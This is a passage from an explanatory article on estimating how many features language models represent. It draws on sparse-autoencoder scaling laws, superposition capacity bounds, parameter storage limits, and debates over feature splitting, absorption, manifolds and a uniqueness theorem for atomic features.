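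Part of the loss must come from features without a latent. To see whether more latents would help, Gao and colleagues trained dictionaries of many sizes on GPT-4 and fitted a formula for the reconstruction error L, expressed as a share of the variance:

L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

The left term shrinks as the number of latents n grows. The right term, the *irreducible loss*, depends only on the active count k. For k = 128, the formula simplifies to

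L = 2.14/n^0.22 + 0.177

At 16 million latents, the error is 23.2% of the variance. Only 5.5 percentage points of that depend on the number of latents, so the error would stay above 17.7% however large the dictionary was. A billion latents would bring it down to 19.9%, and a trillion to 18.2%.

If the formula is right, at least three-quarters of the error at 16 million latents would remain however large the dictionary became. Gao and colleagues had not expected this irreducible term, but the formula fitted much better with it. They suggest that activations may contain other kinds of structure or plain noise, which is far harder for a dictionary to capture.

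The term can't be literally irreducible, because a dictionary with a latent for every data point would have no error. It describes the dictionary sizes that Gao and colleagues tested and may not hold at a trillion latents. They also found that larger models in the GPT-4 family need more latents to reach the same error. This is consistent with larger models having more features but doesn't prove it.

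Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the error directly in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. They used public dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, with activations from about 247,000 tokens. For each dictionary, they fit a linear rule to predict the error from the original activations. Such a rule should work fairly well if the error consists of features that have no latent yet, because a linear probe can estimate each missing feature's strength from the activations.

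The rule predicted about half of the error, ranging from 15% to 72% across dictionaries. This linear part of the error shrank as the dictionaries grew. In the middle layers, the nonlinear part stayed about the same size across dictionaries of very different widths with the same active count. In some other layers, it shrank a little.

Engels and colleagues then trained a new dictionary on each part of the error to check whether the nonlinear part contains undiscovered features. The dictionary for the nonlinear part did slightly worse. It left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its latents scored about five percentage points lower on an automated test of interpretability. In another test, they kept a dictionary's directions but used a better method to choose the strengths on each token. This reduced the total error by 3–5% but left the nonlinear part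 almost unchanged.

They conclude that the nonlinear part of the error probably contains fewer missing features than the linear part. The nonlinear part still matters, because each part harmed the model's predictions roughly in proportion to its size. When they extended the trend to much larger dictionaries, the curve leveled off above the nonlinear part, which suggests that even a huge dictionary would leave some linear error as well.

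Only the part of the error that shrinks as dictionaries grow is good evidence of missing features, and even that part may have another cause. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) fitted scaling laws to 844 Gemma Scope dictionaries covering all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models. The error fell faster with dictionary size in some layers than in others, and the geometry of the activations helped predict these differences in both models. Activations that lie on curved surfaces are harder to rebuild from a few straight directions, so a slow fall in error could reflect curvature as well as a long tail of rare features.

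Plausible disagreement about how much of the error comes from missing features changes the estimate of m by a factor of more than a thousand. With s = 1 and the Sonnet dictionary's 12 million alive latents, as before, the layer has 100 billion features if missing features account for 35% of all activity, about 800 million if they account for 20%, and about 76 million if they account for 10%.

### Why a rising curve doesn't give a total

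So far, larger dictionaries have continued to yield latents for new concepts. This shows that there are more features to find, but not how many. Researchers could estimate the total if the number of concepts found levelled off as dictionaries grew.

Ecologists have the same problem when they estimate the number of species in a forest from a limited sample. One standard tool is the Good–Turing estimator, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. In the form given in *Estimating the Shannon Entropy Using the Pitman–Yor Process* (2026), it is

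unseen share ≈ number of species seen exactly once / number of observations

The unseen share is the chance that the next observation belongs to a species not yet in the sample. A sample with many species seen only once has probably missed many others that are about as rare.

Suppose researchers could observe true features one at a time, and a million features appeared exactly once in ten million observations. The estimator would put the unseen share at 10%. That 10% might consist of a billion features that each appear once in ten billion observations, or a trillion that each appear once in ten trillion. In either case, about a million of them would appear once in the sample. About 500 of the billion features would appear twice, compared with fewer than one of the trillion, but nobody could pick out those 500 from the more common features that also appear twice.

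The sample can therefore show how much activity the unseen features account for, but not how many there are. *Two Questions about Data-Oriented Parsing* makes the same point about language, where finding the frequency of any one unseen item requires knowing the total number of items, which the Good–Turing method doesn't supply. Other methods assume a particular distribution, such as Zipf's law, and extend it beyond the sample, which brings back the uncertainty about s.

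Unlike an animal, which belongs to one species, a token has many features at once. *A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models* (Ayed, Battiston and colleagues, 2019) extends the method to such observations. Its estimator has the same form as the original and predicts how many new features the next observation will contain. If a million features had each appeared on exactly one of ten million tokens, the next token would contain 0.1 new features on average, or one every ten tokens. Like the original, the estimator covers only the next observation and does not give a total.

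No one seems to have published an attempt to apply any of these estimators to latents. In a simple version, researchers could easily count the latents that fire exactly once in a test and use that count to help predict how many of the apparently dead ones would fire in a longer test. The largest Sonnet dictionary has about 22 million dead latents, and it would be useful to know how many of them just fire rarely. But because researchers choose the number of latents before training, this method couldn't estimate how many features never got a latent.

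Comparing separately trained dictionaries comes closer to showing how many features are still missing. Ecologists often use a similar comparison to estimate the size of an animal population. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and count how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. If they mark 100 fish and 20 of the next 100 they catch are marked, they estimate a population of 500.

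Peng, Kleinberg and Garg trained dictionaries with 16,384 latents on five different sets of text, and any two of them shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. If we treat each pair as two random samples from the same set of features, these overlaps imply a rough total of 28,000 to 63,000 features. That is less than half the number of latents in the largest dictionary they trained on the same models, so the estimate is almost certainly too low. The method assumes that every feature is equally likely to get a latent, but dictionaries trained on different texts tend to find the same common features and miss the same rare ones.

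## How many features could fit inside one layer?

Entity counts and growing dictionaries are evidence about the features a model has, but geometry limits how many could fit in a layer. If one layer had room for only ten million features, estimates in the billions would be wrong for that layer, however much information the model stores.

### Nearly perpendicular directions

A layer has room for far more than d nearly perpendicular directions because random directions barely overlap when d is large. If a coin toss sets each of a direction's d numbers to +1/√d or −1/√d, the direction has length 1. The overlap between two such directions is their dot product, a sum of d small terms with random signs that mostly cancel. Overlaps average zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is 0.01 when d = 10,000.

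Garg and colleagues use a standard inequality to bound the rare large overlaps. The chance that two random directions have an overlap above μ or below −μ is at most 2·exp(−dμ²/2). Since m directions form about m²/2 pairs, the chance that any pair breaks the limit is at most m²·exp(−dμ²/2). If this is below 1, some set of m directions must stay within the limit. That is the case whenever

m < exp(dμ²/4)

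With d = 10,000 and μ = 0.1, the right side is e²⁵, or about 72 billion. A layer of that size therefore has room for that many directions, all within six degrees of perpendicular to one another. The capacity grows exponentially with d, so doubling d squares the number.

The formula is just as sensitive to μ. With μ = 0.05, it guarantees only about 520 directions, fewer than the 10,000 that can be exactly perpendicular. So the number of features that fit depends on how much overlap the layer can tolerate, which depends on how many features are active at once.

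### When many features are active together

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists seven quantities that researchers treat as capacity. The number of nearly perpendicular directions is not the most useful of these, because it doesn't account for interference adding up. If 100 features are active at strength 1 and each overlaps by 0.1 with the probe for an absent feature, that probe reads 10 instead of 0.

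Garg and colleagues therefore ask how large d must be for a decoder to recover the strengths of all m features to within an error ε, whichever k of them are active. The required d depends on the decoder.

If the decoder can be any procedure, a d equal to some constant times k log(m/k) is enough. This result comes from compressed sensing, a field that reconstructs signals from fewer measurements than they have entries, assuming most entries are zero. The decoder finds the feature strengths that exactly reproduce the observed activations and have the smallest sum of absolute values. When d is large enough, these are exactly the true strengths.

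A layer can represent many more features than it has dimensions if only a few are active at once, because specifying which ones are active takes little information. Identifying 100 active features out of a billion takes about 2,500 bits, which is a quarter of a bit per dimension in a layer with 10,000 dimensions.

If the decoder must be linear, with one probe vector per feature, the requirement is much stricter. Garg and colleagues prove that d of order k² log m is enough, and that d of order (k²/log k) log(m/k) is necessary. The number of features can still grow exponentially with d, but doubling the active count k now takes roughly four times as many dimensions instead of about twice as many.

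The first half of the proof follows from the random directions above. If each feature's direction is its own probe and all the overlaps between directions are below ε/k, then k or fewer active features can together add at most k × ε/k = ε to any reading. Putting μ = ε/k into the formula for m gives d = 4k² ln m / ε².

The proof that a linear decoder can't do much better starts from an m-by-m table. The entry in row i and column j is the dot product of feature i's probe with feature j's direction, so it measures how strongly feature j registers on feature i's probe. The diagonal entries must be close to 1. Because each probe and each direction is a list of d numbers, the table has rank at most d, meaning that every row is a mixture of the same d rows. Noga Alon proved in 2003 that a large table with low rank and ones on the diagonal must have a sizable entry off the diagonal. Garg and colleagues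 apply this result to the smaller table for every group of about m/4k features. If d is too small, each such group contains a pair in which one feature interferes with the other by more than ε/k.

The proof then uses a graph with a dot for each feature and a line between any two that interfere. Every group of m/4k dots contains a line. By Turán's theorem, the graph must then have enough lines that some probe picks up more than ε/k from each of at least 2k other features. At least k of those contributions have the same sign. When only k features with same-sign contributions are active, their contributions add up and the reading is off by more than ε.

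The same lower bound applies if features are either on or off and each probe's output only has to fall on the correct side of a threshold. Adding an offset and a neuron-like activation function therefore gains almost nothing when the decoder must succeed on every combination of k features.

A simple nonlinearity can help a lot if the readout is allowed to fail on rare combinations of features. Shi and colleagues give the example of two features in one dimension, one stored as +1 and the other as −1. A linear probe can explain at most half of the variance in either feature, however rare they are. A unit that sets negative numbers to zero reads both perfectly unless they occur together, so its error becomes very small as they become rarer.

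### A layer with 10,000 dimensions

If a layer has d = 10,000 dimensions and k = 100 features are active on each token, k² already equals d, and the worst-case guarantee for linear probes is useless. With an allowed error of 0.5, the formula requires 3.3 million dimensions for a billion features, and it guarantees that 10,000 dimensions can hold only one feature. It would guarantee room for a billion features in 10,000 dimensions only if at most five were active at a time.

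Ordinary text is unlikely to activate the worst possible combination of features, so a random combination is a better test. Suppose that all directions are random and every active feature has strength 1. The probe for an absent feature picks up 100 overlaps, each with a random sign and a standard deviation of 0.01. The standard deviation of a sum of independent terms like these grows with the square root of their number, so the total interference has a standard deviation of √100 × 0.01 = 0.1, or √(k/d) for k active features in d dimensions.

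If a reading above 0.5 counts as a detection, an absent feature is falsely detected only when interference exceeds five standard deviations, which happens about 2.9 times in ten million. This produces about 0.3 false detections per token among a million features and about 290 among a billion, where they outnumber the 100 real features almost three to one.

A higher threshold does much better. Absent features vastly outnumber active ones, so it is worth risking a few more misses to prevent false detections. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, derive a threshold that balances the two risks:

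threshold = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(k/d) × (q₀ − q₁)

Here q₀ is the number of standard deviations that a normally distributed variable exceeds once in m − k tries, and q₁ is the same for k tries. For a billion features, q₀ is 6.0 and q₁ is 2.3, so the threshold is 0.68. The table shows the expected errors per token.

| Features in the layer | False detections, threshold 0.5 | Balanced threshold | False detections at balanced threshold | Active features missed at balanced threshold |
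|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.3 | 0.62 | 0.0003 | 0.008 |
| 1 billion | 290 | 0.68 | 0.004 | 0.08 |
| 1 trillion | 290,000 | 0.74 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Under these assumptions, even simple linear probes could identify the active features among a billion with about one error every 12 tokens. But the assumptions are generous, because real features vary in strength. At a threshold of 0.68, the probes would miss a feature with strength 0.6 about 80% of the time.

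The result also depends heavily on how many features are active. Tripling that number to 300, close to the upper limit reported for the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, turns a nearly perfect reading into a poor one. The interference then has a standard deviation of 0.17, and even the balanced threshold produces about 3,000 false detections per token among a billion features and misses about 32 of the 300 active ones.

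Anything else in the residual stream increases the effective number of active features. Li and colleagues show that if the features of interest make up only a quarter of the active directions, the layer needs four times as many dimensions.

Arranging the directions more cleverly than at random wouldn't reduce the average interference. Shi and colleagues state a classical bound: for m directions of length 1 in d dimensions, the squared overlaps over all ordered pairs add up to at least m(m − d)/d. For a billion features in 10,000 dimensions, this means a typical overlap of at least 0.01, which random directions already achieve. A model could still benefit if the larger overlaps were between features that never occur together.

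More features can fit if the decoding is non-linear. According to Li and colleagues, minimizing total feature strength recovers a typical set of k active, non-negative features out of m from about 2k ln(m/k) noiseless measurements, one per dimension. With a billion features in total, 100 active features would need about 3,200 dimensions and 300 would need about 9,000, so 10,000 dimensions would be enough for either.

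However, a sparse autoencoder's encoder reads each latent with a single dot product, so it has the same interference problem as the linear probes. Even a complete dictionary with every direction correct may therefore not reliably identify which features are active.

Reading features is easier for the model because it never has to read them all at once. Garg and colleagues point out that the next layer has only as many probes as it has neurons. If it has 40,000 neurons and each reads one feature with a threshold of 0.5, together they make a false detection about once every 90 tokens, even if the earlier layer holds a billion features. The 290 false detections mainly matter to someone who wants a full list.

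### Features have to be computed as well as stored

A layer with tens of thousands of neurons could produce hundreds of millions of features only if each neuron helped compute many of them. Researchers call this *computation in superposition*.

A standard test case is the AND of two features, a new feature that is present only when both are, such as "large non-capital city" AND "in New York state". Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, showed how a small layer can compute many ANDs at once. They connect each neuron to a random subset of the features and set its offset so that it fires only if at least two features in its subset are active. To read the AND of features A and B, they average the outputs of all the neurons connected to both. If A and B are both active, all of these neurons fire. Otherwise few of them do, because few other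 features are active.

Each layer reads features with small errors, which grow from layer to layer. Hänni and colleagues follow each computing layer with one that reduces these errors. This lets a network of width d run a circuit with about d^1.5 features per layer, ignoring logarithmic factors. For d = 10,000, that would be about a million features, far fewer than the billions the layer could store.

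Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, came closer to d² features with a different design. It sends both inputs of each AND to that AND's own random set of neurons, called its *channel*. Each neuron in the channel adds its inputs and subtracts 1, so it stays at zero unless both are present. The channels overlap, which creates some noise that further layers reduce by averaging and remove with a threshold. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) attributes the near-quadratic capacity to this thresholding after each stage, whereas Hänni and colleagues carry approximate linear readings from layer to layer.

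Both constructions work only if very few features are active at once. The width that Hänni and colleagues' construction needs grows with the square of the number of active features, so 100 active features use up all 10,000 dimensions. The resources that Adler and Shavit's construction needs grow exponentially with that number. Neither paper shows that a layer with 100 active features could compute even a million new ones.

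Adler and Shavit also prove an upper limit, which holds for any design. It rests on a counting argument. Suppose that one architecture can perform any of F different tasks, depending only on how someone sets its parameters. The parameters then have to specify which task it is, and that takes at least log₂ F bits for almost all the tasks. A set of m features can come out in m! different orders, so a network that can be set up to produce any of them needs about

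log₂(m!) ≈ m(log₂ m − 1.44) bits

The requirement is about 28 bits per feature when the number of features, m, is a billion. It still grows as m log m if the network is allowed to be wrong on a constant fraction of inputs. A layer of d neurons with d inputs each has d² parameters, so it can compute at most on the order of d²/log d features. Adler and Shavit describe this as the first limit on capacity that isn't exponential.

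The formula gives a rough ceiling on how many new features a layer can compute. In a common design with d = 10,000, the neurons of one layer have about 8d², or 800 million, parameters. If all 16 bits of every parameter carried useful information, the ceiling would be about 470 million features. At a more realistic 2 bits per parameter, it would be about 65 million.

The residual stream can contain more features than a single layer can produce, because each layer adds its results to those of the layers before it. At 65 million features per layer, the first 25 layers of a model could supply 1.6 billion. By this count, a middle layer could hold a billion features, but only if the earlier layers used almost all their capacity to make them.

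The model also can't store every combination of features it could compute, so only some combinations can have their own direction. Li and colleagues note that k active features form k(k − 1)/2 active pairs, so 100 active features form 4,950. If the layer wrote the AND of every pair back into 10,000 dimensions, the interference would have a standard deviation of 0.7, which is too much to read a signal of 1 reliably.

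Trained networks may not use any of these designs. Adler and Shavit report that later work found their channels in small networks trained in the usual way. *Compressed Computation* (2025) found dense circuits in small networks that learned to compute the ANDs of all pairs of inputs. Li and colleagues caution that such learned solutions may work differently from the theoretical ones.

In a related test task, a network must compute more simple functions than it has neurons. Researchers first thought a network trained on this task was computing in superposition, but a follow-up showed it was not. *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) trained a network on the task with an objective that penalizes large errors more heavily, and this network does seem to compute in superposition. Replacing its learned weights with a simple hand-designed code raised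 the error to only about 1.1 to 1.2 times its original level. This is reasonable evidence that training can produce computation in superposition, but only in a toy model. No one has measured how much computation in superposition a frontier model does.

### How much the parameters can hold

The "realistic" figure of 2 bits comes from *Physics of Language Models*, in which Allen-Zhu (2024) trained models on controlled sets of facts, such as the capital of a country, and measured how many bits of knowledge they stored. The limit was about 2 bits per parameter, even after each parameter was compressed to 8 bits. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters can store 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu estimates is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain together.

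In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues used random data instead, which has no general patterns to learn. They trained hundreds of models with between 500,000 and 1.5 billion parameters and found that the models could memorize at most about 3.6 bits per parameter. Applying either figure to a frontier model assumes that it still holds at hundreds of times the size.

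To convert bits into a number of entities, we need to know how many bits each entity takes up. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) measured storage with synthetic biographies in which each person has about 47.6 bits of information, not counting the name. Real entities probably need more. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 gave about 24 facts per entity in the inventory described earlier. If we assume 10 bits per fact and 60 bits for the name, each entity takes up about 300 bits. The table assumes that the model uses all its parameters to store entities.

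| Parameters | 2 bits per parameter, 47.6 bits per entity | 3.6 bits per parameter, 47.6 bits per entity | 2 bits per parameter, 300 bits per entity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 290 million | 530 million | 47 million |
| 70 billion | 2.9 billion | 5.3 billion | 470 million |
| 1 trillion | 42 billion | 76 billion | 6.7 billion |

A trillion-parameter model could apparently store billions of entities, well above the tens or hundreds of millions that frontier models seem to hold. But that estimate is an upper limit under ideal conditions. Models also need parameters for grammar, reasoning and everything else, and Allen-Zhu found that capacity depends on how long a model is trained and how good its data is.

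Another estimate is much lower. Lu and colleagues (2024), cited in Li's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, estimated that memorizing all the facts in Wikidata would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. Wikidata has about 100 million items, so each would take about 10,000 parameters, or 20,000 bits at 2 bits per parameter. That is more than 400 times the figure for a synthetic person. Wikidata items have more facts, but the gap also suggests that the ideal figures overstate what models achieve with realistic data.

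### What the ceilings rule out

These limits make some public figures harder to believe. Amodei suggested that even a small model may contain a billion concepts. If "small" means 7 billion parameters, the model has 14 to 25 bits for each concept, depending on which storage estimate is right. By Adler and Shavit's count, a model needs about 28 bits per feature to specify how a billion arbitrary features are arranged, before it stores any facts about them.

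A trillion features, the top of OpenAI's range, would be even harder to fit. If they were arbitrary, they would take about 38 trillion bits, or 19 trillion parameters at 2 bits per parameter.

The theorem applies to an architecture that must be able to produce any arbitrary arrangement of features, not to any single trained model. Adler and Shavit suggest that the argument might be extended to language models by showing that training on differently shuffled texts produces different functions, but they don't prove it. Features that follow a regular pattern can take far fewer bits than arbitrary ones, so a small model could hold a billion concepts if most of them are systematic combinations of a much smaller number.

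Hänni and colleagues prove that a sufficiently wide layer with random, untrained weights lets a linear probe read the AND of any pair of its input features. With 45,000 input features, there are about a billion pairs. A researcher with the right probes could therefore read about a billion features from such a layer, even though it has learned nothing and no later layer uses any of them.

For this reason Hänni and colleagues warn that a successful probe isn't strong evidence that a model uses the concept, and they say the same caution applies to features found by sparse autoencoders. A capacity bound can't show that a model uses a concept, or how many features it learned in training, because the bound depends on d, k and the number of parameters, which can be the same for a trained model and an untrained one.

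## Is there a definite number of features to count?

Larger dictionaries add latents for things that smaller ones missed, but they also divide the same material more finely. If this division can continue indefinitely, the number of features depends on how finely a researcher chooses to divide a model's activations. In the estimates so far, m, the true number of features, is instead a fixed property of the model, like its number of neurons.

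### Splitting and combining

Templeton and colleagues found one latent for San Francisco in the smallest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, two in the middle one, and eleven that were more specific in the largest. This pattern is called *feature splitting*. The number of alive latents grew about 11-fold from the smallest dictionary to the largest, so San Francisco's share of them hardly changed. Splitting doesn't account for everything in the two larger dictionaries, though, because both had a group of latents about earthquakes that resembled nothing in the smallest.

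Splitting alone doesn't rule out a definite total. Sonnet may represent eleven separate things about San Francisco, and the smallest dictionary may have had too few latents to separate them. But it is hard to know when to stop enlarging the dictionary, because we can't tell from a latent whether it has reached the model's own level of detail.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether dictionaries ever reach a *canonical* set of units, meaning one that is unique, complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (none of its units breaks down into smaller parts).

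"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tested whether dictionaries were complete by moving latents from larger ones into smaller ones, mainly using dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents for the smallest GPT-2. If a transplanted latent improves the reconstruction, it adds information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it makes the reconstruction worse, it overlaps with what the smaller dictionary already had, so the same information is added twice. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest, including one that fires on the phrase "make sure". The small dictionaries were therefore incomplete, but there could still be a definite total that a larger dictionary could reach.

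The results on atomicity are a bigger problem. Some latents in the larger dictionaries resembled several latents in a smaller one, as if training had combined them. Leask and colleagues illustrate a possible reason with the example of a model that represents three colors and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents, one for each color and shape, needs two active latents to describe a blue square. A dictionary with nine latents, one for each combination, needs only one. The sparsity penalty therefore favors the larger dictionary, even though its latents contain no new information about the model.

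Counting combinations of features as separate features can inflate the total. If a model represents ten properties that each have ten possible values, it has 100 basic features and 10 billion combinations. A dictionary could grow to billions of entries without adding any basic features beyond the original 100.

Leask and colleagues tested whether real latents are combinations by training a second dictionary on the 49,152 directions in a GPT-2 dictionary. The second dictionary had to rebuild each direction from about four of its own 2,304 entries. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into entries for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The second dictionary's entries also resembled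 the latents of an ordinary dictionary of about the same size.

This is good evidence that many latents share parts, but weaker evidence that they consist of nothing else. The second dictionary explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. Some of the rest could be a component specific to Einstein, in which case Einstein would still belong on the list. Leask and colleagues also studied only two small models and no very large dictionaries, and they say they are uncertain whether canonical units exist.

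They recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the task. If they are right that no single size is correct, the number of features depends on the level of detail chosen, and the same model could have a million features at one level and a billion at another.

### Gaps in general latents

The sparsity penalty can also keep a latent for a general concept from activating on some texts that involve the concept. Suppose a model represents California and San Francisco with two perpendicular directions of length 1, and every text about San Francisco activates both. If a dictionary has a separate latent for each direction, the penalty on such a text is 2λ. If the San Francisco latent's direction is instead the sum of the two, the California latent can stay inactive on that text. The reconstruction is still perfect, but the penalty is only about 1.41λ, which is λ times the length of the combined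 direction.

This is called *absorption*. *A is for Absorption* (2024) considers a general feature and a specific one that implies it. It proves that the sparsity penalty keeps falling as the specific feature's latent encodes more of the general feature, while reconstruction stays perfect. Training therefore pushes toward full absorption if the specific feature ever occurs.

The result is a California latent that fires on Los Angeles and Sacramento but not on San Francisco. The dictionary still has two latents for two features, so the count is right. But a researcher who tests the California latent on texts about San Francisco will wrongly conclude that the dictionary has no such latent. The California latent also fires less often than its feature occurs, which distorts any estimate of the Zipf exponent s based on how often latents fire.

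### Features that vary continuously

Some features may have no natural unit for counting. Leask and colleagues cite earlier work in which latents for the days of the week formed a circle in GPT-2's activations. A feature that varies over a curve or surface like this is called a *feature manifold*. The circle could count as one feature, as two because it spans two dimensions, or as seven because there are seven days.

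A model could have infinitely many features, depending on how we count them. In Anthropic's July 2024 notes, Olah considers a model that represents the days of the week along a curve, with midnight on Tuesday as a point between Tuesday and Wednesday. Every point on the curve has its own meaning and direction, so each behaves like an ordinary feature. Since no point is more special than its neighbors, there is no clear reason to count only some of them, and counting them all would give an infinite number.

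A dictionary has to cover a curve with a finite number of latents. When Michaud and colleagues trained small dictionaries on points from a circle, adding latents kept lowering the loss slightly, because each latent could cover a shorter arc. They call this *tiling*. They worry that a large dictionary might use most of its latents for tiling common manifolds instead of finding rare features.

Their analysis extends the model in which a dictionary gives latents to features in order of frequency. Suppose that the loss on a manifold with n latents is proportional to 1/n^β, so a small β means that extra latents keep helping for a long time. One more latent then lowers the loss by about

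(frequency of the manifold) × β / n^(1+β)

A latent for a new, discrete feature lowers the loss by roughly that feature's frequency. The next latent goes wherever it lowers the loss most. Michaud and colleagues show that the number of features found grows more slowly than the dictionary when s > 1 + β, where s is the Zipf exponent (equivalently, β < α, where α = s − 1). If every feature is a manifold of this kind, the number found grows as n^((1+β)/s). With s = 1.5 and β = 0.05, ten times as many latents find only about five times as many features.

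A single manifold can cause the problem. Michaud and colleagues simulated a layer with s = 1.5 in which only the most common feature was a manifold. When β was much smaller than α, a dictionary with 100 million latents found only 3 million features. The other 97 million all tiled the manifold. The formula above gives nearly the same result for β = 0.05, since the two gains balance at about the 2.9-millionth feature. With a billion latents, they balance at about the 15-millionth.

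Whether this happens in real models depends on β and s, and neither is well known. Michaud and colleagues measured a β of about 0.05 for artificial manifolds shaped like hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions. At that β, discovery would fall behind if s is above 1.05. The estimates of s based on Gemma Scope and on the dividing line in the Sonnet dictionaries are below 1.05, while the two based on language-model scaling are above it.

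The Sonnet estimate assumed one latent per feature and relied on the finding that the frequency a concept needs to get its own latent falls roughly as 1/n. If tiling dominates, the formula above implies that this frequency falls as 1/n^(1+β), whatever the value of s. With β = 0.05, an 11-fold larger dictionary would lower it about 12-fold rather than 11-fold. That difference is too small to detect with three dictionaries, so the Sonnet data fit both an s of 1 with little tiling and a larger s with a lot of tiling.

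The best evidence against heavy tiling is another experiment by Michaud and colleagues. When they let the points vary in intensity (their distance from the origin), tiling stopped at about two latents per dimension. A latent's strength can't be negative, so a dictionary needs one latent for each direction along each axis. A circle in a plane would therefore take about four latents, however large the dictionary.

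Michaud and colleagues consider this the more realistic case. It also fits Olah's definition of a linear representation, under which every point on a manifold can shrink toward zero as the feature gets weaker.

Dictionaries for real models provide a little more evidence. Heavy tiling should produce many latents that point in almost the same direction, but Michaud and colleagues found few in Gemma Scope. Some dictionaries had 10 to 100 latents nearly parallel to a neighbor, but in the one they examined closely, the neighbor was always dead. Near-parallel latents were more common in a dictionary for an image model, though they may be duplicates. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether heavy tiling occurs in practice.

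If tiling stops early, manifolds make "a billion features" ambiguous by only a modest factor. For example, a billion latents might cover 250 million circles, with four latents per circle. If tiling doesn't stop, we can infer very little about the number of features from the number of latents.

### A theorem that fixes the number

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg argue that there is a definite list after all. They call its members *atomic features* and prove that the list is unique under three assumptions:

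- The activations are exactly a weighted sum of m directions, with no negative strengths and at most k features active on any text.
- The directions are different enough that no combination of up to 2k of them comes close to cancelling out. Two different sets of k features then never produce the same activations.
- Features combine freely. Every set of k features occurs together in some texts, with a wide variety of strengths.

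The theorem applies to any other dictionary that also rebuilds all the activations exactly and has sufficiently different directions. Such a dictionary must use at least k entries on some text. If it has fewer than m entries in total, it must use at least 2k of them on some text. If it has exactly m entries and never uses more than k on any text, it is the original dictionary in a different order.

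Peng, Kleinberg and Garg give the example of someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree" for the pair. The word is efficient until the person sees a tree without a sidewalk. Describing that tree takes two words, such as "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk", while an ordinary vocabulary needs only "tree".

The proof that a smaller dictionary must double its active count links each true feature to the entries that a rival dictionary uses to rebuild that feature's direction. Any group of up to 2k true features is linked to at least as many rival entries, because the features' directions are independent. If the rival never uses 2k entries at once, any group of up to k true features is linked to fewer than 2k entries. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg show that these two facts about small groups are enough to pair every true feature with its own rival entry, so the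 rival must have at least m entries. They verified their results with the proof checker Lean.

The theorem defines m without relying on human judgments about concepts. It is the size of the smallest dictionary that rebuilds every activation exactly, always using fewer than twice the minimum number of active features. If the assumptions hold, the claim that a model has a billion features is either true or false.

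The assumption that features combine freely is the most doubtful. It fails in the example with colors and shapes because no square is both entirely blue and entirely red, so the dictionary with nine latents doesn't contradict the theorem. Language also has many features that can't occur together. And with a billion features and 100 active at a time, there are about 10^742 possible sets, far more than any real collection of texts could include.

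The second theorem, which says that larger dictionaries recover more and more of the most common features, assumes much less. For any two features, each must sometimes appear without the other, and when features appear together, every mix of their strengths must sometimes occur. These conditions favor basic features over combinations. A single "blue square" latent can't rebuild both a slightly blue, very square shape and a very blue, slightly square one, but separate latents for "blue" and "square" can.

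Even this weaker assumption rules out general features that accompany specific ones, such as California with San Francisco. A third theorem covers families of one general feature and two specific ones. If the family is common enough and the dictionary has the right active count, a large enough dictionary has separate latents for all three features. Their directions are no longer unique, because part of the general direction can move into the specific ones, but the latents still fire on the right texts and each family still has three members.

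This seems to conflict with the proof that training favors absorption, but Peng, Kleinberg and Garg limit how many latents can be active instead of penalizing activity. If the limit leaves room for both the general and the specific latent, silencing one of them has no benefit.

### Do real dictionaries behave this way?

The theory predicts that many latents persist as dictionaries grow. This fits the results for the two embedding models' 4,096-latent dictionaries, where roughly 70% of latents persisted. With 32,768 latents, the share was 49% for Google's Gemini Embedding 2 and 39% for Nvidia's Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B.

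Some latents fail to match because of chance in training. When Peng, Kleinberg and Garg retrained the Gemini dictionaries from a different random starting point, 87% of the latents reappeared at the smaller size and only 54% at the larger. A persistence of 49% is therefore close to the 54% that retraining alone achieves. This comparison makes the result more favorable to the theory, but it also means that nearly half of the latents in the larger dictionary weren't reproducible.

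A match required an overlap of at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to about 45 degrees. A latent that mixes two perpendicular features equally has an overlap of 0.707 with each, so it would just pass as a match for either one. Persistence is good evidence that similar directions recur across dictionaries, but it doesn't show that those directions are atomic.

More surprisingly, the theory predicts that general latents lost to splitting will return in larger dictionaries. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg tested this with three hierarchies with known answers: the first letters of 200,000 English words, the countries and continents of about 69,000 cities, and the classification of about 123,000 species. For each category, they looked for the single latent that best identified its members. At every level of each hierarchy, these latents identified their categories best, on average, in the dictionaries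 with 65,536 or 131,072 latents.

The whole sequence occurs in the Gemini model for words that begin with "a". In a dictionary with 512 latents, one latent fired on nearly all of these words. With 2,048 latents, the best latent for "a" fired on only 24% of words that begin with "ab" and 34% of those that begin with "ap". Other latents fired on the rest, and their directions mixed the general feature with a specific one. With 131,072 latents, the latent for "a" fired on 95% of the "ab" words and 93% of the "ap" words, and "ab" and "ap" also had their own latents.

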